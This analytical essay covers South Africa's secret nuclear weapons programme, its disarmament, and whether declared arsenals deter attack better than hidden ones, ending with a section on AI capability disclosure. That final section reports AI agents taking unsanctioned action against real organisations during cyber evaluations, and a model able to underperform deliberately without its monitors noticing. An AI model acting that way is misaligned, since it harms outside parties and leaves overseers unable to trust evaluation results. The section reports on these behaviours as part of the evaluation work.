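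Engineers sank two shafts, 216 and 385 metres deep, at the Vastrap range in the Kalahari desert. They planned a "cold" test for August 1977, a rehearsal with everything in place except the highly enriched uranium. A Soviet satellite photographed the site on 30 July, and a week later the Soviet government told the United States. Western governments assumed that a real explosion was coming. The French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel its sale of power reactors to South Africa. The Atomic Energy Board sealed the shafts and left the site.

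South African officials say that they planned only a rehearsal in August 1977, and the uranium records support this claim, convenient as it is for them. According to Barletta and Ellington, the country's enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium on 30 January 1978. South Africa therefore had nothing to explode in August 1977, though it planned a real test for the following year.

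South African leaders learned from the episode that preparing a test in view of satellites brought the penalties of having a weapon before they had one. They may have risked an attack as well as the loss of reactors. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, told David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that in 1976 Moscow had raised the idea of a pre-emptive strike on the Y-Plant and Washington had rejected it. Gerhardt heard this from a Russian, so his account is second-hand.

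### Six bombs behind a sign marked "Workshop"

By November 1979 the Y-Plant had produced 55 kilograms of 80 per cent enriched uranium, enough for a device the Board had built the year before. (Stumpf cites this date as proof that South Africa did not cause the flash of September 1979.) No aircraft could deliver the device, and the government kept it for a demonstration.

Armscor, the state arms company, then took over production. It finished its first bomb in April 1982 but did not produce one that met all its engineers' safety and reliability rules until August 1987. A modified Buccaneer bomber could carry it. By 1989 Armscor had completed three more, for a total of six devices, and had the uranium core for a seventh. De Klerk said the government considered seven the minimum for testing and for keeping a credible deterrent afterwards.

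Albright describes how Armscor hid the work. Its factory stood inside a vehicle-testing ground, and the turn-off was signposted only "Workshop". Managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof in case it attracted foreign intelligence agencies. Trucks carried uranium scrap back to the nuclear corporation at night. Secrecy also slowed the programme, because Armscor had to make many parts itself.

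### The three phases

Mark Bell's *Apartheid and Aggression*, a study based on archives and interviews with former officials, quotes an internal memorandum that called the opening phase a "strategy of uncertainty". The memorandum's reasoning was that more uncertainty would produce more deterrence. André Buys, who chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, described the later phases to Bell.

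| Phase | When | What the government would do | Who would learn of the bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Until a serious threat arose | Neither confirm nor deny | Nobody for certain |
| Two | The military balance turned against South Africa | Tell the United States, and perhaps Britain, in private | One or two governments |
| Three | No help came | Explode a device underground | Every government with seismic data |
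| Three, continued | The threat remained | Explode a bomb from an aircraft over the ocean, about 1,000 kilometres to the south | Everyone, who would also see that South Africa could deliver it |

The government never published the threshold for phase two. Several former officials told Bell that a Cuban or Angolan invasion of Namibia, the territory South Africa controlled on its north-western border, would have met it.

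During phase one, the government kept the factories secret but let ministers hint at the weapons. In 1979 Prime Minister P. W. Botha said that enemies might find out "we have military weapons they don't know about". In 1988 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, announced that South Africa could make a nuclear weapon if it wanted to (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *South African Nuclear Program*, 2018). The government also denied having any nuclear weapons. De Klerk later said of the denials, "It wasn't a lie", because the aim was to leave people unsure.

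Officials also debated a fourth phase, in which South Africa would use nuclear weapons against troops crossing its border. Buys says the politicians never approved it. De Klerk told parliament the government never intended to use the bombs. That may be true of the approved plan, but it leaves out the debate. Roger Jardine, a science official of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, did not believe such assurances. Albright reports that many in the ANC thought the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans to defend white rule.

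### April 1978, October 1978 or November 1986?

Different accounts give each of these dates for the strategy's approval, but April 1978 is the best supported. Stumpf says the prime minister formally approved a deterrent strategy that month, and Barletta and Ellington and Bell give the same date. Vorster was still prime minister, with P. W. Botha as his defence minister.

The October date comes from a related decision. Armscor officials say that Botha shifted the programme's emphasis from peaceful explosives to weapons a month after he succeeded Vorster. November 1986 is too late for the original approval, and probably refers to a mid-1980s review in which, according to Albright, the government reaffirmed the strategy.

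When Vorster approved the strategy, South Africa was still a year and a half away from having enough uranium for one bomb. The details changed later. Buys remembers a plan to approach Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who were not both in office until 1981.

### Weapons meant to bring in a patron

The political scientist Vipin Narang, whose theory covers this kind of plan, sorts the nuclear strategies of countries other than the superpowers into three groups, according to an Arms Control Association review of his book. A country with an *assured retaliation* strategy threatens to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Under *asymmetric escalation*, a country threatens to use them first against a conventional attack. A country with a *catalytic* strategy uses a small arsenal to make a superpower, usually the United States, intervene on its behalf.

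Narang told MIT News that a catalytic strategy is meant to make a superpower patron more reliable in a conflict, and he gave Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s as examples. It is doubtful that Israel meant its nuclear preparations in 1973 as a signal. South Africa's intention is clearer because its officials have described their plan, but the country never reached phase two.

The theory explains why South Africa hid its bombs from nearly everyone while planning to tell Washington. The United States wanted to prevent another country from becoming openly nuclear, so South Africa could offer to stay silent in return for help. Announcing the bombs in 1979 would have made that offer impossible and harmed South Africa immediately. A CIA assessment found that the political and economic damage from exposure strongly influenced how boldly South African leaders pursued the programme,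 and that this damage fell most directly on the country's civilian nuclear industry.

Private disclosure would also have made it easier for Washington to agree to help South Africa. An American president could have pressed Moscow to restrain its allies without saying why, and other governments would not have had to respond to an unannounced bomb. After a public test, the president could no longer have kept South Africa from becoming openly nuclear, and Congress and the newspapers would have been watching any help he gave it.

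### Would Washington have helped?

South African officials had studied how the United States treated other countries that sought the bomb, including India, and many believed Washington would make concessions to prevent an open test. Pik Botha promised Reagan that South Africa would not test without telling Washington first. Bell treats the promise as part of the plan, and it would have given South Africa a natural way to begin phase two. In 1984 the CIA thought that a threat to test would "put the United States in an awkward position".

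South Africa planned to blackmail the United States by revealing its bombs because it did not trust Washington to help it otherwise. When the Americans expected a South African test in 1977, they joined the Soviet Union and France in pressing the country to stop and offered it nothing. South African leaders also believed that Washington had encouraged their 1975 invasion of Angola and then abandoned them when Congress banned aid to groups fighting there. In 1977 their ambassador wrote that South Africa could expect "little overt understanding and no assistance". Reagan was friendlier, but he had to fight Congress over sanctions.

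The 1977 precedent may be misleading, however, because South Africa was not facing an invasion then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open test would harm the United States by 40 and that helping South Africa would harm it by 25. Washington could instead threaten sanctions, which would do it no harm and would prevent the test with probability r.

Expected harm from relying on threats = (1 − r) × 40

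In 1977 South Africa had reactors to lose and no enemy army at its border, so r might have been 0.9. The expected harm is then 4, and threats are the better choice for Washington. A government that feared for its survival would care much less about sanctions. If r falls to 0.2, the expected harm is 32, and helping is better. The plan therefore made sense only as a last resort.

The strategy also depended on South Africa making only a modest request. If the burden of helping rose to 60, Washington would refuse even in the second case, and sending American troops to defend apartheid would have done a president great political damage. Diplomatic pressure on Moscow and Havana was a more realistic hope, but it might not have stopped an army that had already crossed the border.

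The lack of a nuclear test was a smaller problem. A threat to test requires only a device that will probably explode, and engineers can largely check a gun-type design like South Africa's without an explosion. The South Africans had fired a full-scale model with natural uranium and, separately, had briefly brought highly enriched uranium to the point of a chain reaction. Buys was convinced that the device would work because the Hiroshima bomb had worked without a prior test. Asked whether the bombs would have exploded, Armscor's head, Tielman de Waal, said, "Never has such a device been built that did not work," though he was generalizing from very few devices.

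Armscor argued that Western governments would not take the threat seriously unless South Africa could deliver its bombs. Bell thinks a crude device was enough, and he is right about the threat to test. A deliverable bomb would have mattered more if the Americans had asked whether South Africa could do more than test one. As an arms company, Armscor also had its own reasons to want a better weapon.

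The demonstration itself was a greater weakness. The government kept the 1979 device for it, but Armscor did not fully trust that device to detonate as intended. Its less enriched uranium would also have halved the yield, from 10–18 kilotons to perhaps 5–9. A fizzle like North Korea's first test would have removed much of the pressure on Washington to act.

South Africa came closest to phase three between June and October 1988, when Armscor built a hangar over one of the old shafts to check whether it was still usable. Soldiers held target practice nearby as cover, and workers carried away the water they pumped out so that it would not stain the desert. Some South African officials believe that foreign intelligence noticed anyway, and that this led Western governments to press the Soviet Union and Cuba to leave Angola. The timing fits, since Cuba agreed to withdraw that December, but it also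 fits the simpler explanation that Moscow was already giving up its ambitions abroad. South Africa had also tried hard to hide the work, so any signal was accidental.

### Disarming in secret

The Cuban withdrawal removed the main threat the bombs were meant to counter. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and told senior advisers that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons. Production stopped in November, and on 26 February 1990 he ordered the destruction of the bombs. Buys, who had helped plan their use, agreed with the decision: "it was threat based, and the threat has disappeared."

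De Klerk denied that he dismantled the bombs to keep them from a future black government, but officials around him had at least discussed what an ANC government would mean for the nuclear programme. A South African Department of Foreign Affairs memorandum of 17 November 1989, on a lunch with the Atomic Energy Corporation, covers the subject. The memorandum does not prove that this prospect decided the matter, and the end of the war is sufficient reason on its own, but it leaves his denial open to doubt.

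Workers began dismantling the bombs in July 1990. De Klerk chose to have them take apart one complete bomb at a time, which left South Africa with a deterrent until the last one was dismantled. Removing half of every bomb first would have disabled the whole arsenal quickly. A retired physicist, Wynand Mouton, audited the work.

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 without mentioning the bombs. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material and existing facilities but not its past weapons. According to Stumpf, the government feared that an admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Armscor's workers took out walls and broke up the factory's concrete floor to remove radioactive traces, so that officials could plausibly deny the programme had existed. Several of them thought nobody would ever reveal it.

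### The confession of March 1993

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors arrived in November 1991 and soon suspected a weapons programme, because South Africa had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. They had to keep their suspicions confidential, but the press learned of the stockpile. By late 1992 the ANC was accusing the government of hiding some of the uranium.

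De Klerk told parliament that such charges were harming South Africa's nuclear exports. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after his speech, judged that press reports and outside scrutiny "probably forced de Klerk's hand". It added that he wanted to settle the question before sharing power with the ANC. De Klerk called the disclosure voluntary, and legally it was, but he would probably have preferred to say nothing.

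Some of the benefits that de Klerk listed in the speech came from joining the NPT, not from the disclosure. Joining was the reason the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions and South Africa had regained its seat at the IAEA's General Conference. Admitting to the bombs made his other declarations more credible and earned him credit as the first leader to give up bombs his country had built. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported that the State Department called the announcement and South Africa's cooperation with inspectors "major positive steps".

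The disclosure did de Klerk little harm. In 1979 an admission could have brought sanctions or even an attack. By 1993 South Africa had no arsenal to attack or bargain over, and it had broken no promise under the NPT. Silence had become riskier than disclosure because inspectors or an ANC government might have exposed the programme, and South Africa would then have looked like Iraq, which had violated the treaty while a member.

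After the speech, Carlin (1993), in *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'*, reported that officials had confirmed shredding the relevant documents. The ANC welcomed the speech but demanded details of foreign help, although de Klerk had said that South Africa never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. Albright found little sign that Israel had helped design the bombs, but reported that South Africa obtained a small stock of tritium from Israel and other sources in the mid-1970s. Tritium can boost a bomb's yield, although South African officials said they had not used it for that.

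### How inspectors checked the account

The inspectors had to establish whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who worked on the case for the IAEA, write in the agency's *Bulletin* that the team compared operating records with accounting records from the same period and analysed the material itself. An enrichment plant separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium but does not create any, so the amount that went into the Y-Plant must equal the amount in its products and waste.

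In September 1992 this calculation showed an "apparent discrepancy", which could have meant hidden uranium or poor bookkeeping. Bookkeeping errors were likely because the plant had lost material in chemical reactions. After a serious reaction in August 1979, it delivered no more highly enriched uranium for almost two years.

After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and widened its task to include the weapons programme. South Africa let the team visit every site the programme had used, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). In July 1993 Armscor filled the Kalahari shafts with concrete while inspectors watched. That September the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the Y-Plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

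Albright's figures support the same conclusion. He estimates that the plant produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent in its lifetime. Seven 55-kilogram cores would have used 385 kilograms, leaving 15, far too little for another bomb of the same design. His estimate is rounded and depends partly on South African information, so it cannot rule out a small hidden stock.

Inspectors could measure the uranium long after the bombs were gone, but they could not measure what the government had intended to do with the bombs. Officials destroyed the last documents on nuclear policy on the day of de Klerk's speech. The surviving evidence for the three phases is a few papers and the memories of men who had good reason to describe the bombs as a bluff.

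## Have declared arsenals deterred attack better than undeclared ones?

South Africa dismantled its bombs without ever carrying out its plan to reveal them in a crisis. Israel and India kept theirs, and both have since been attacked. Egypt and Syria invaded territory that Israel occupied, Iraq and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, and Pakistan and China sent soldiers into territory that India claims. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal and India declared its own in 1998, so these attacks alone do not show which choice deters better.

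A nuclear weapon may also limit an attack that it fails to prevent. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) argues that a state without nuclear weapons that fights a nuclear opponent works out which actions would be too likely to provoke a nuclear strike. It then gambles that, if it avoids those actions, using the bomb would do its opponent more harm than good. A weak state has more room to fight this way than a strong one, because its army is less of a threat to the opponent's survival. To show that the bomb restrained an attacker, we need to know that the attacker believed its opponent had one, that it limited its aims, and that it did so because of the bomb. The last is the hardest to show, since weak states limit their aims anyway.

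### Egypt and Syria in 1973

In 1966 Anwar Sadat, later Egypt's president, told the US secretary of state that Egypt would have to launch a preventive war if Israel acquired a nuclear bomb. Egypt never launched such a war. By October 1973, when Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, Egyptian leaders believed that Israel had nuclear weapons and Egyptian officers were planning on that assumption.

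Sadat planned to cross the Suez Canal, dig in, and make the United States press Israel for a settlement. In 1971 he had told Soviet officials that he needed to gain "only ten centimeters of land east of Suez". Egypt moved 90,000 soldiers and 850 tanks across the canal in two days, but Sadat had privately ordered his generals to take only six to ten miles, though he told his Syrian allies that he would go much further. Early in the war he sent a message through Henry Kissinger that Egypt "did not intend to deepen the engagements or widen the confrontation". He later ordered an advance towards the mountain passes deeper in the Sinai, against his generals' advice. Avey explains this as an attempt to relieve Syria, whose army was close to collapse.

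Direct testimony shows that the bomb entered into these plans. A former Egyptian officer recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders". General Gamasy, one of the war's planners, also thought Israel was unlikely to use the bomb if Egypt respected its pre-1967 borders. But the former officer added that crossing those borders was beyond Egypt's capacity. Avey does not claim that the bomb forced Egypt to fight a limited war. Egypt would probably have drawn up much the same plan if Israel had had no nuclear weapons.

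Syria's case is weaker. According to one account that Avey reports, Syrian troops halted on the Golan Heights on 7 October partly to signal that they would go no further. But President Assad also wanted a quick ceasefire to keep what he had taken.

A declaration would have told Egypt nothing new, but it might have affected Egypt's estimate of whether Israel would use the bomb. Egyptian leaders expected Washington to hold Israel back, partly because the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. An Israeli strike would also have broken Golda Meir's understanding with Nixon, though the Egyptians presumably did not know its terms. A state that has promised to keep its weapons hidden has one more reason not to use them, which can reassure a well-informed enemy. Egypt also counted on the danger of a Soviet response to restrain Israel, but that danger would have been the same for a declared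 arsenal.

### Missiles from Iraq and Iran

In January and February 1991, during the war over Kuwait, Iraq fired about 40 ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at Israel. Saddam Hussein had no doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons. In April 1990 he had threatened to answer a nuclear attack with chemical weapons and to burn half of Israel. He hoped the missiles would provoke Israel to retaliate and that Arab governments would then leave the American-led coalition, so the threat of retaliation was a poor deterrent.

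Iraq had chemical weapons but did not put them on the missiles it fired at Israel, so Israel's undeclared arsenal may have deterred a chemical attack. But Iraq also did not use them on the American, British and French troops who were driving it out of Kuwait, and those countries have declared arsenals. The United States had warned Saddam not to use chemical weapons, and he may have doubted that his chemical warheads would work. Nobody can say with confidence which of these nuclear powers he feared. Cohen mentions an allegation that Israel put its nuclear infrastructure on alert during the war, but there is no evidence that Saddam knew of an alert.

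Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time in April 2024, with about 300 drones and missiles, after Israel had bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Iran gave its neighbours notice and said afterwards that it considered the matter closed. In October 2024 it fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. The exchanges of June 2025 and 2026 were much larger, but Israel attacked first in both wars, the second time together with the United States.

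Iranian officials have treated Israel's nuclear arsenal as a fact for decades, but Iran still fired at Israeli cities and, in 2026, towards the Dimona reactor. Its aims in 2024 were clearly limited. It also had good non-nuclear reasons for restraint, including Israel's air force and missile defences and the risk of war with the United States, and no public evidence shows that Israel's nuclear weapons mattered more. Avey's reasoning fits the later wars too. Iran's missiles could kill people and wreck buildings but could not conquer Israel, so Iran could expect Israel to respond with aircraft rather than nuclear weapons.

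### India after it declared

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan declared their arsenals, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Pakistan knew that India had the bomb and kept the operation small. Alexander Montgomery, reviewing Vipin Narang's book on regional nuclear powers in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), notes that Pakistan took pains to use only light troops out of uniform. Fear of India's nuclear weapons could explain this restraint, but Pakistan also had reason to fear India's much larger army.

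There is better evidence that Pakistan's bomb restrained India. The Indian air force had orders not to cross the Line of Control, and Montgomery agrees with Narang that concern about Pakistani nuclear weapons led to the deaths of Indian soldiers. According to the general theory of coercion in *Threading the Needle* (2025), a nuclear state can make a nuclear rival back down by threatening a limited conventional success, provided that its own arsenal would survive an attack and so discourages the rival from escalating. But the state has to hold back, which makes it harder to win.

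In May 2020 Chinese troops moved into areas of Ladakh, in the western Himalayas, that India considers its own. On 15 June the two sides fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indians died, and China acknowledged four deaths. Sawhney (2023), an Indian defence commentator, writes that China took a reported 2,000 square kilometres, and he concludes that India's nuclear weapons failed to deter it. He adds that in 2023 India still had no operational missile able to cover most of China.

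Sawhney is right that the tests did not deliver what Vajpayee's letter to Clinton promised. But Ladakh is weak evidence about deterrence. A threat to destroy cities over an empty valley is not credible, whether or not the state making it has declared its arsenal. China believed in the Indian bomb and kept its actions far below any level that might have led India to use it. China also had a strong interest in avoiding a conventional war, and Chinese and Indian patrols had confronted each other on this border before and after 1998.

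Declared arsenals did not prevent fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India began striking targets in Pakistan. Cronin, of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that the strikes went deep into the country and came near sensitive military sites. Pakistan retaliated, and the fighting stopped after four days. India described its first strikes as limited and said it had avoided military targets, which suggests concern about escalation. Both governments accepted a ceasefire quickly, but the United States was also pressing them to stop, and neither had prepared for a long war.

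Pakistan offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because it moved from an undeclared arsenal to a declared one in 1998. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace*, studies the change in nuclear posture that Pakistan made that year, from what he calls a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation, which threatens first use. India kept the same posture throughout, so a change in its behaviour might be due to Pakistan's change. Narang finds that India grew more cautious, citing its restraint in 1999, in 2001–02 and after the Mumbai attacks of 2008.

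India had also held back in the crises of 1986–87 and 1990, when it deployed troops without invading. Montgomery counts that as a political success for Pakistan's undeclared weapon. India has since become bolder against a Pakistan with declared weapons. It sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and struck much more widely in 2025. Better precision weapons and Indian public anger over militant attacks probably explain this more than Pakistan's 1998 declaration does.

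### Angola and Korea

South Africa's only serious war while it had nuclear weapons was in Angola, which it had invaded. In 1988 Cuban troops pushed south towards Namibia, and in June a Cuban air raid at Calueque, just north of the border, killed about a dozen South African soldiers. Fidel Castro later said that the Cubans had advanced in groups of no more than about a thousand men in case South Africa launched a nuclear strike. If so, they took the possibility seriously even though South Africa had not declared its weapons, and they changed how they advanced but did not stop.

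Several former officials described a Cuban crossing into Namibia as the threshold for telling Washington about the bombs. The Cubans did not cross, but this is weak evidence that the weapon deterred them, because they didn't know where that threshold lay and peace talks were already under way. An invasion would have put at risk the agreement they reached in December, which met their stated aims of getting South Africa out of Angola and securing Namibia's independence.

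No state has attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, the best record of any state in this comparison. It is also the hardest record to interpret, because no state launched a major attack on North Korea between the 1953 armistice and that test either. North Korea's artillery could already shell Seoul, and it had an alliance with China. In 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two bombs, the United States considered striking its reactor and decided against it.

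Years without an attack on North Korea are weak evidence that its bomb deters one. Suppose the bomb cut the chance of an attack from 2 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. Twenty years without an attack would then be likely either way, with a probability of about 90 per cent with the bomb and 67 per cent without it, even though the bomb had removed three-quarters of the danger.

Whether nuclear weapons have made North Korea more aggressive is a separate question. In 2010 the country shelled a South Korean island, and an international investigation found that it had sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. Some people saw this as a sign that nuclear weapons had made it bolder, but North Korean commandos had tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, long before the country had the bomb. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues that fear of uncontrolled escalation still restrains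 nuclear states, including North Korea.

Cronin contrasts North Korea with Iran, which in his view stayed close enough to a bomb to provoke an attack but not close enough to prevent one. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran, not North Korea. The comparison is a fair argument for North Korea's decision to end doubt about its weapon, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of declaring an arsenal, since Iran had no bomb to declare.

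### What the statistical studies compare

Political scientists have tried to avoid relying on single cases by counting all of them. Avey reports sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between states without nuclear weapons. But the groups differ greatly in size. In 2010 there were nine nuclear-armed states and about 185 others, which makes 36 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons, about 1,700 in which one did and about 17,000 in which neither did. Pairs with one nuclear state had therefore fought far more often relative to their number, probably because the nuclear states include the great powers, which fight far from home.

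So few pairs of states are both nuclear-armed that their effect on war is hard to estimate. A 2009 study found that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the analysis and traced that figure to a computational error (LSE, 2013). Their paper, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, finds that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely to go to war. Pairs in which only one state has the bomb have more low-level clashes but no more wars. Bell and Miller think the extra clashes occur because a state's interests expand after it gets the bomb, not because it uses the bomb as a shield while attacking stronger neighbours.

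A hypothetical example shows how fragile such estimates are. If an ordinary pair of states has one chance in 10,000 of going to war in a given year, 36 nuclear pairs with the same risk would produce about 0.07 wars in twenty years. There would probably be no war, whether or not nuclear weapons deter, but a single war would make nuclear pairs look about fourteen times as warlike as the rest. Some datasets do record one war, Kargil, because they count a conflict as a war once 1,000 people have died in battle. Montgomery suggests that India's caution about Pakistan's bomb may have raised Indian casualties enough to push the total past 1,000.

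Bell and Miller pooled all pairs of states, most of which have nothing to fight about. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* reanalyses their data with methods that allow for differences between pairs, and reaches a different conclusion. The finding that the bomb emboldens its owners becomes less reliable, while a deterrent effect holds up. Bailo and Goldsmith, in *No paradox here*, also object to pooling, and build an artificial comparison case for what would have happened without the bomb. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results to the omission of indirect conflicts from most studies. That omission matters for Israel and India, whose enemies have often acted through militant groups.

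Other studies test whether nuclear weapons help a state compel a rival to change what it is already doing. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 such military threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the state that used them. Matthew Kroenig, who had found that states with larger nuclear arsenals tend to win crises, defended his result on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva and criticized their dataset.

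Another Duck of Minerva post explains why success rates can mislead. If strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and each side gets its way half the time, their success rates are identical, but strong states gain 45 per cent on average and weak ones 15. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that a target that can see a crisis coming may give way before anyone issues a threat, so the threats on record mostly involve well-matched opponents. For the same reason, the meagre concessions North Korea has won since 2007 don't prove that its declared arsenal has no bargaining value.

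None of these studies separates declared from undeclared arsenals. Most record only whether a state has nuclear weapons, a practice Narang (2013) criticizes in *What Does it Take to Deter*. He sorts states by posture instead and finds that only asymmetric escalation deters conventional attack. Small arsenals did little, and even assured retaliation failed to stop intense fighting. His catalytic group (Israel until 1990, South Africa and early Pakistan) contains only undeclared arsenals, and they deterred little. But he puts India under assured retaliation from 1974, when it denied having weapons, and Israel there after 1991, although Israel still doesn't acknowledge its arsenal. The catalytic group's poor record therefore doesn't show what declaring would have changed.

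### States choose silence for reasons that also keep them safe

Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, sees a deeper problem in Narang's figures. A dangerous neighbour makes a state more likely to be attacked and also more likely to choose a particular posture. Unless the analysis accounts for that danger, the neighbour's effect can look like the posture's. Narang replies that he did include the balance of conventional forces, and that the bias works against his finding, because the most threatened states choose asymmetric escalation and still suffer fewer attacks. This is a good reply for asymmetric escalation, but it doesn't help with the catalytic states, whose poor record may be due to their neighbours.

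Opacity raises the same difficulty. Israel stays silent largely to keep American support, and American weapons and diplomacy also protect it. If Israel is safer, its silence, its bomb and the alliance could each be part of the reason. Its change of posture after 1991 is just as hard to explain. A post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) endorsed Narang's argument that the Gulf War had shaken Israel's trust in Washington. Coe thinks that Israel may have needed American support less once the United States had destroyed much of Iraq's army.

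Declaring an arsenal can also coincide with new dangers. India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other and fought at Kargil the next year. Because the tests were so close together, no one can observe a declared India facing an undeclared Pakistan. Attacks that never happened are even harder to count, since governments rarely record decisions not to go to war, and the archives of North Korea and Iran are closed.

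Attackers in these cases usually knew or strongly suspected that the weapon existed, so declaring it could have added little deterrence. The exception is North Korea in 2006, where there was real doubt and the test removed much of it. The table compares each case with the conditions under which disclosure should benefit a state. India's nuclear tests fit those conditions worst, because there was little doubt about its capability and the penalties were real. That leaves prestige and the approaching test ban as explanations for the choice.

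| Case and choice | Doubt among rivals | Penalties for showing it | Countermeasures open to rivals | Prestige from showing it | Attacks while it had the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, nuclear: declared in 1998 | Low about the bomb; high about the hydrogen bomb | American sanctions, which faded within three years | Pakistan tested in reply | High, especially at home | Kargil 1999, China 2020, Pakistan 2025; all limited |
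| India, anti-satellite: shown in 2019 | Some, since nobody had seen it work | Almost none | Moving satellites; jamming instead of striking | High | No known physical attack on its satellites, before or after |
| North Korea, nuclear: declared from 2006 | High at first; low after 2017 | UN sanctions, severe only from 2016 | Missile defence, of uncertain value | Some at home; recognition still withheld abroad | None, as in the decades before |
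| Israel, nuclear: never declared | Almost none about the bomb; some about when Israel would use it | Loss of American diplomatic cover; possible loss of aid | Few against the bomb itself; more if Israel revealed how it protects it | Small | 1973, 1991, 2024 to 2026 |
| South Africa, nuclear: hidden until 1993 | Considerable, and intended | High until it disarmed; low afterwards | An attack on its enrichment plant | Little for the bombs; some for giving them up | Fighting in Angola; no invasion of Namibia |

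## Do AI developers and governments have similar reasons to announce or hide capabilities?

Foreign seismic stations recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, so its government could decide only what to say about them. A company that finds a dangerous ability in one of its AI models can usually decide whether outsiders hear of it. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, chose to announce that their new models were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Their reasons resemble those of states that tested weapons. One large difference is that the companies wanted disclosure to lead to countermeasures, which states fear.

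### An evaluation instead of an explosion

AI's closest equivalent to a weapons test is a *capability evaluation*, in which testers give a model tasks and record how many it completes. In cybersecurity, the simpler tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is harder because the model must chain many steps to take over a simulated network. Testers can also ask the model to find zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't know about. This task most resembles a detonation, because the target is real and the software's makers can confirm the flaw.

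All of this happens on computers that the developer or its testers control. Two evaluations in July 2026 became visible from outside, but only by accident. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents, models that act on their own with software tools, taking sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Victims of such an accident learn that something attacked them, but they learn much less about what the model can do than a seismologist learns about a bomb from a tremor.

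An evaluation score is also weaker evidence than a yield. AISI found that Anthropic's model kept improving as testers let it use more computing power, right up to the limit they had set, so its score was a minimum estimate of its ability. Other scores may be too high. OpenAI's model scored 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench, but the company worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, and built a new test from more recent flaws. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its new model could do this without the monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Outsiders who want a score they can trust therefore need the developer's permission to run their own tests.

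### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that such models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that company engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a way into a system and had a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) the next morning.

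Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89 per cent of cases. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a more independent check. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system.

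Anthropic withheld the model from general sale. It gave access to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also withheld most of its evidence, because software makers had not yet patched over 99 per cent of the flaws. It published its method, which was to run a program in an isolated container and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Publishing the method gave little away, because the model was the scarce part.

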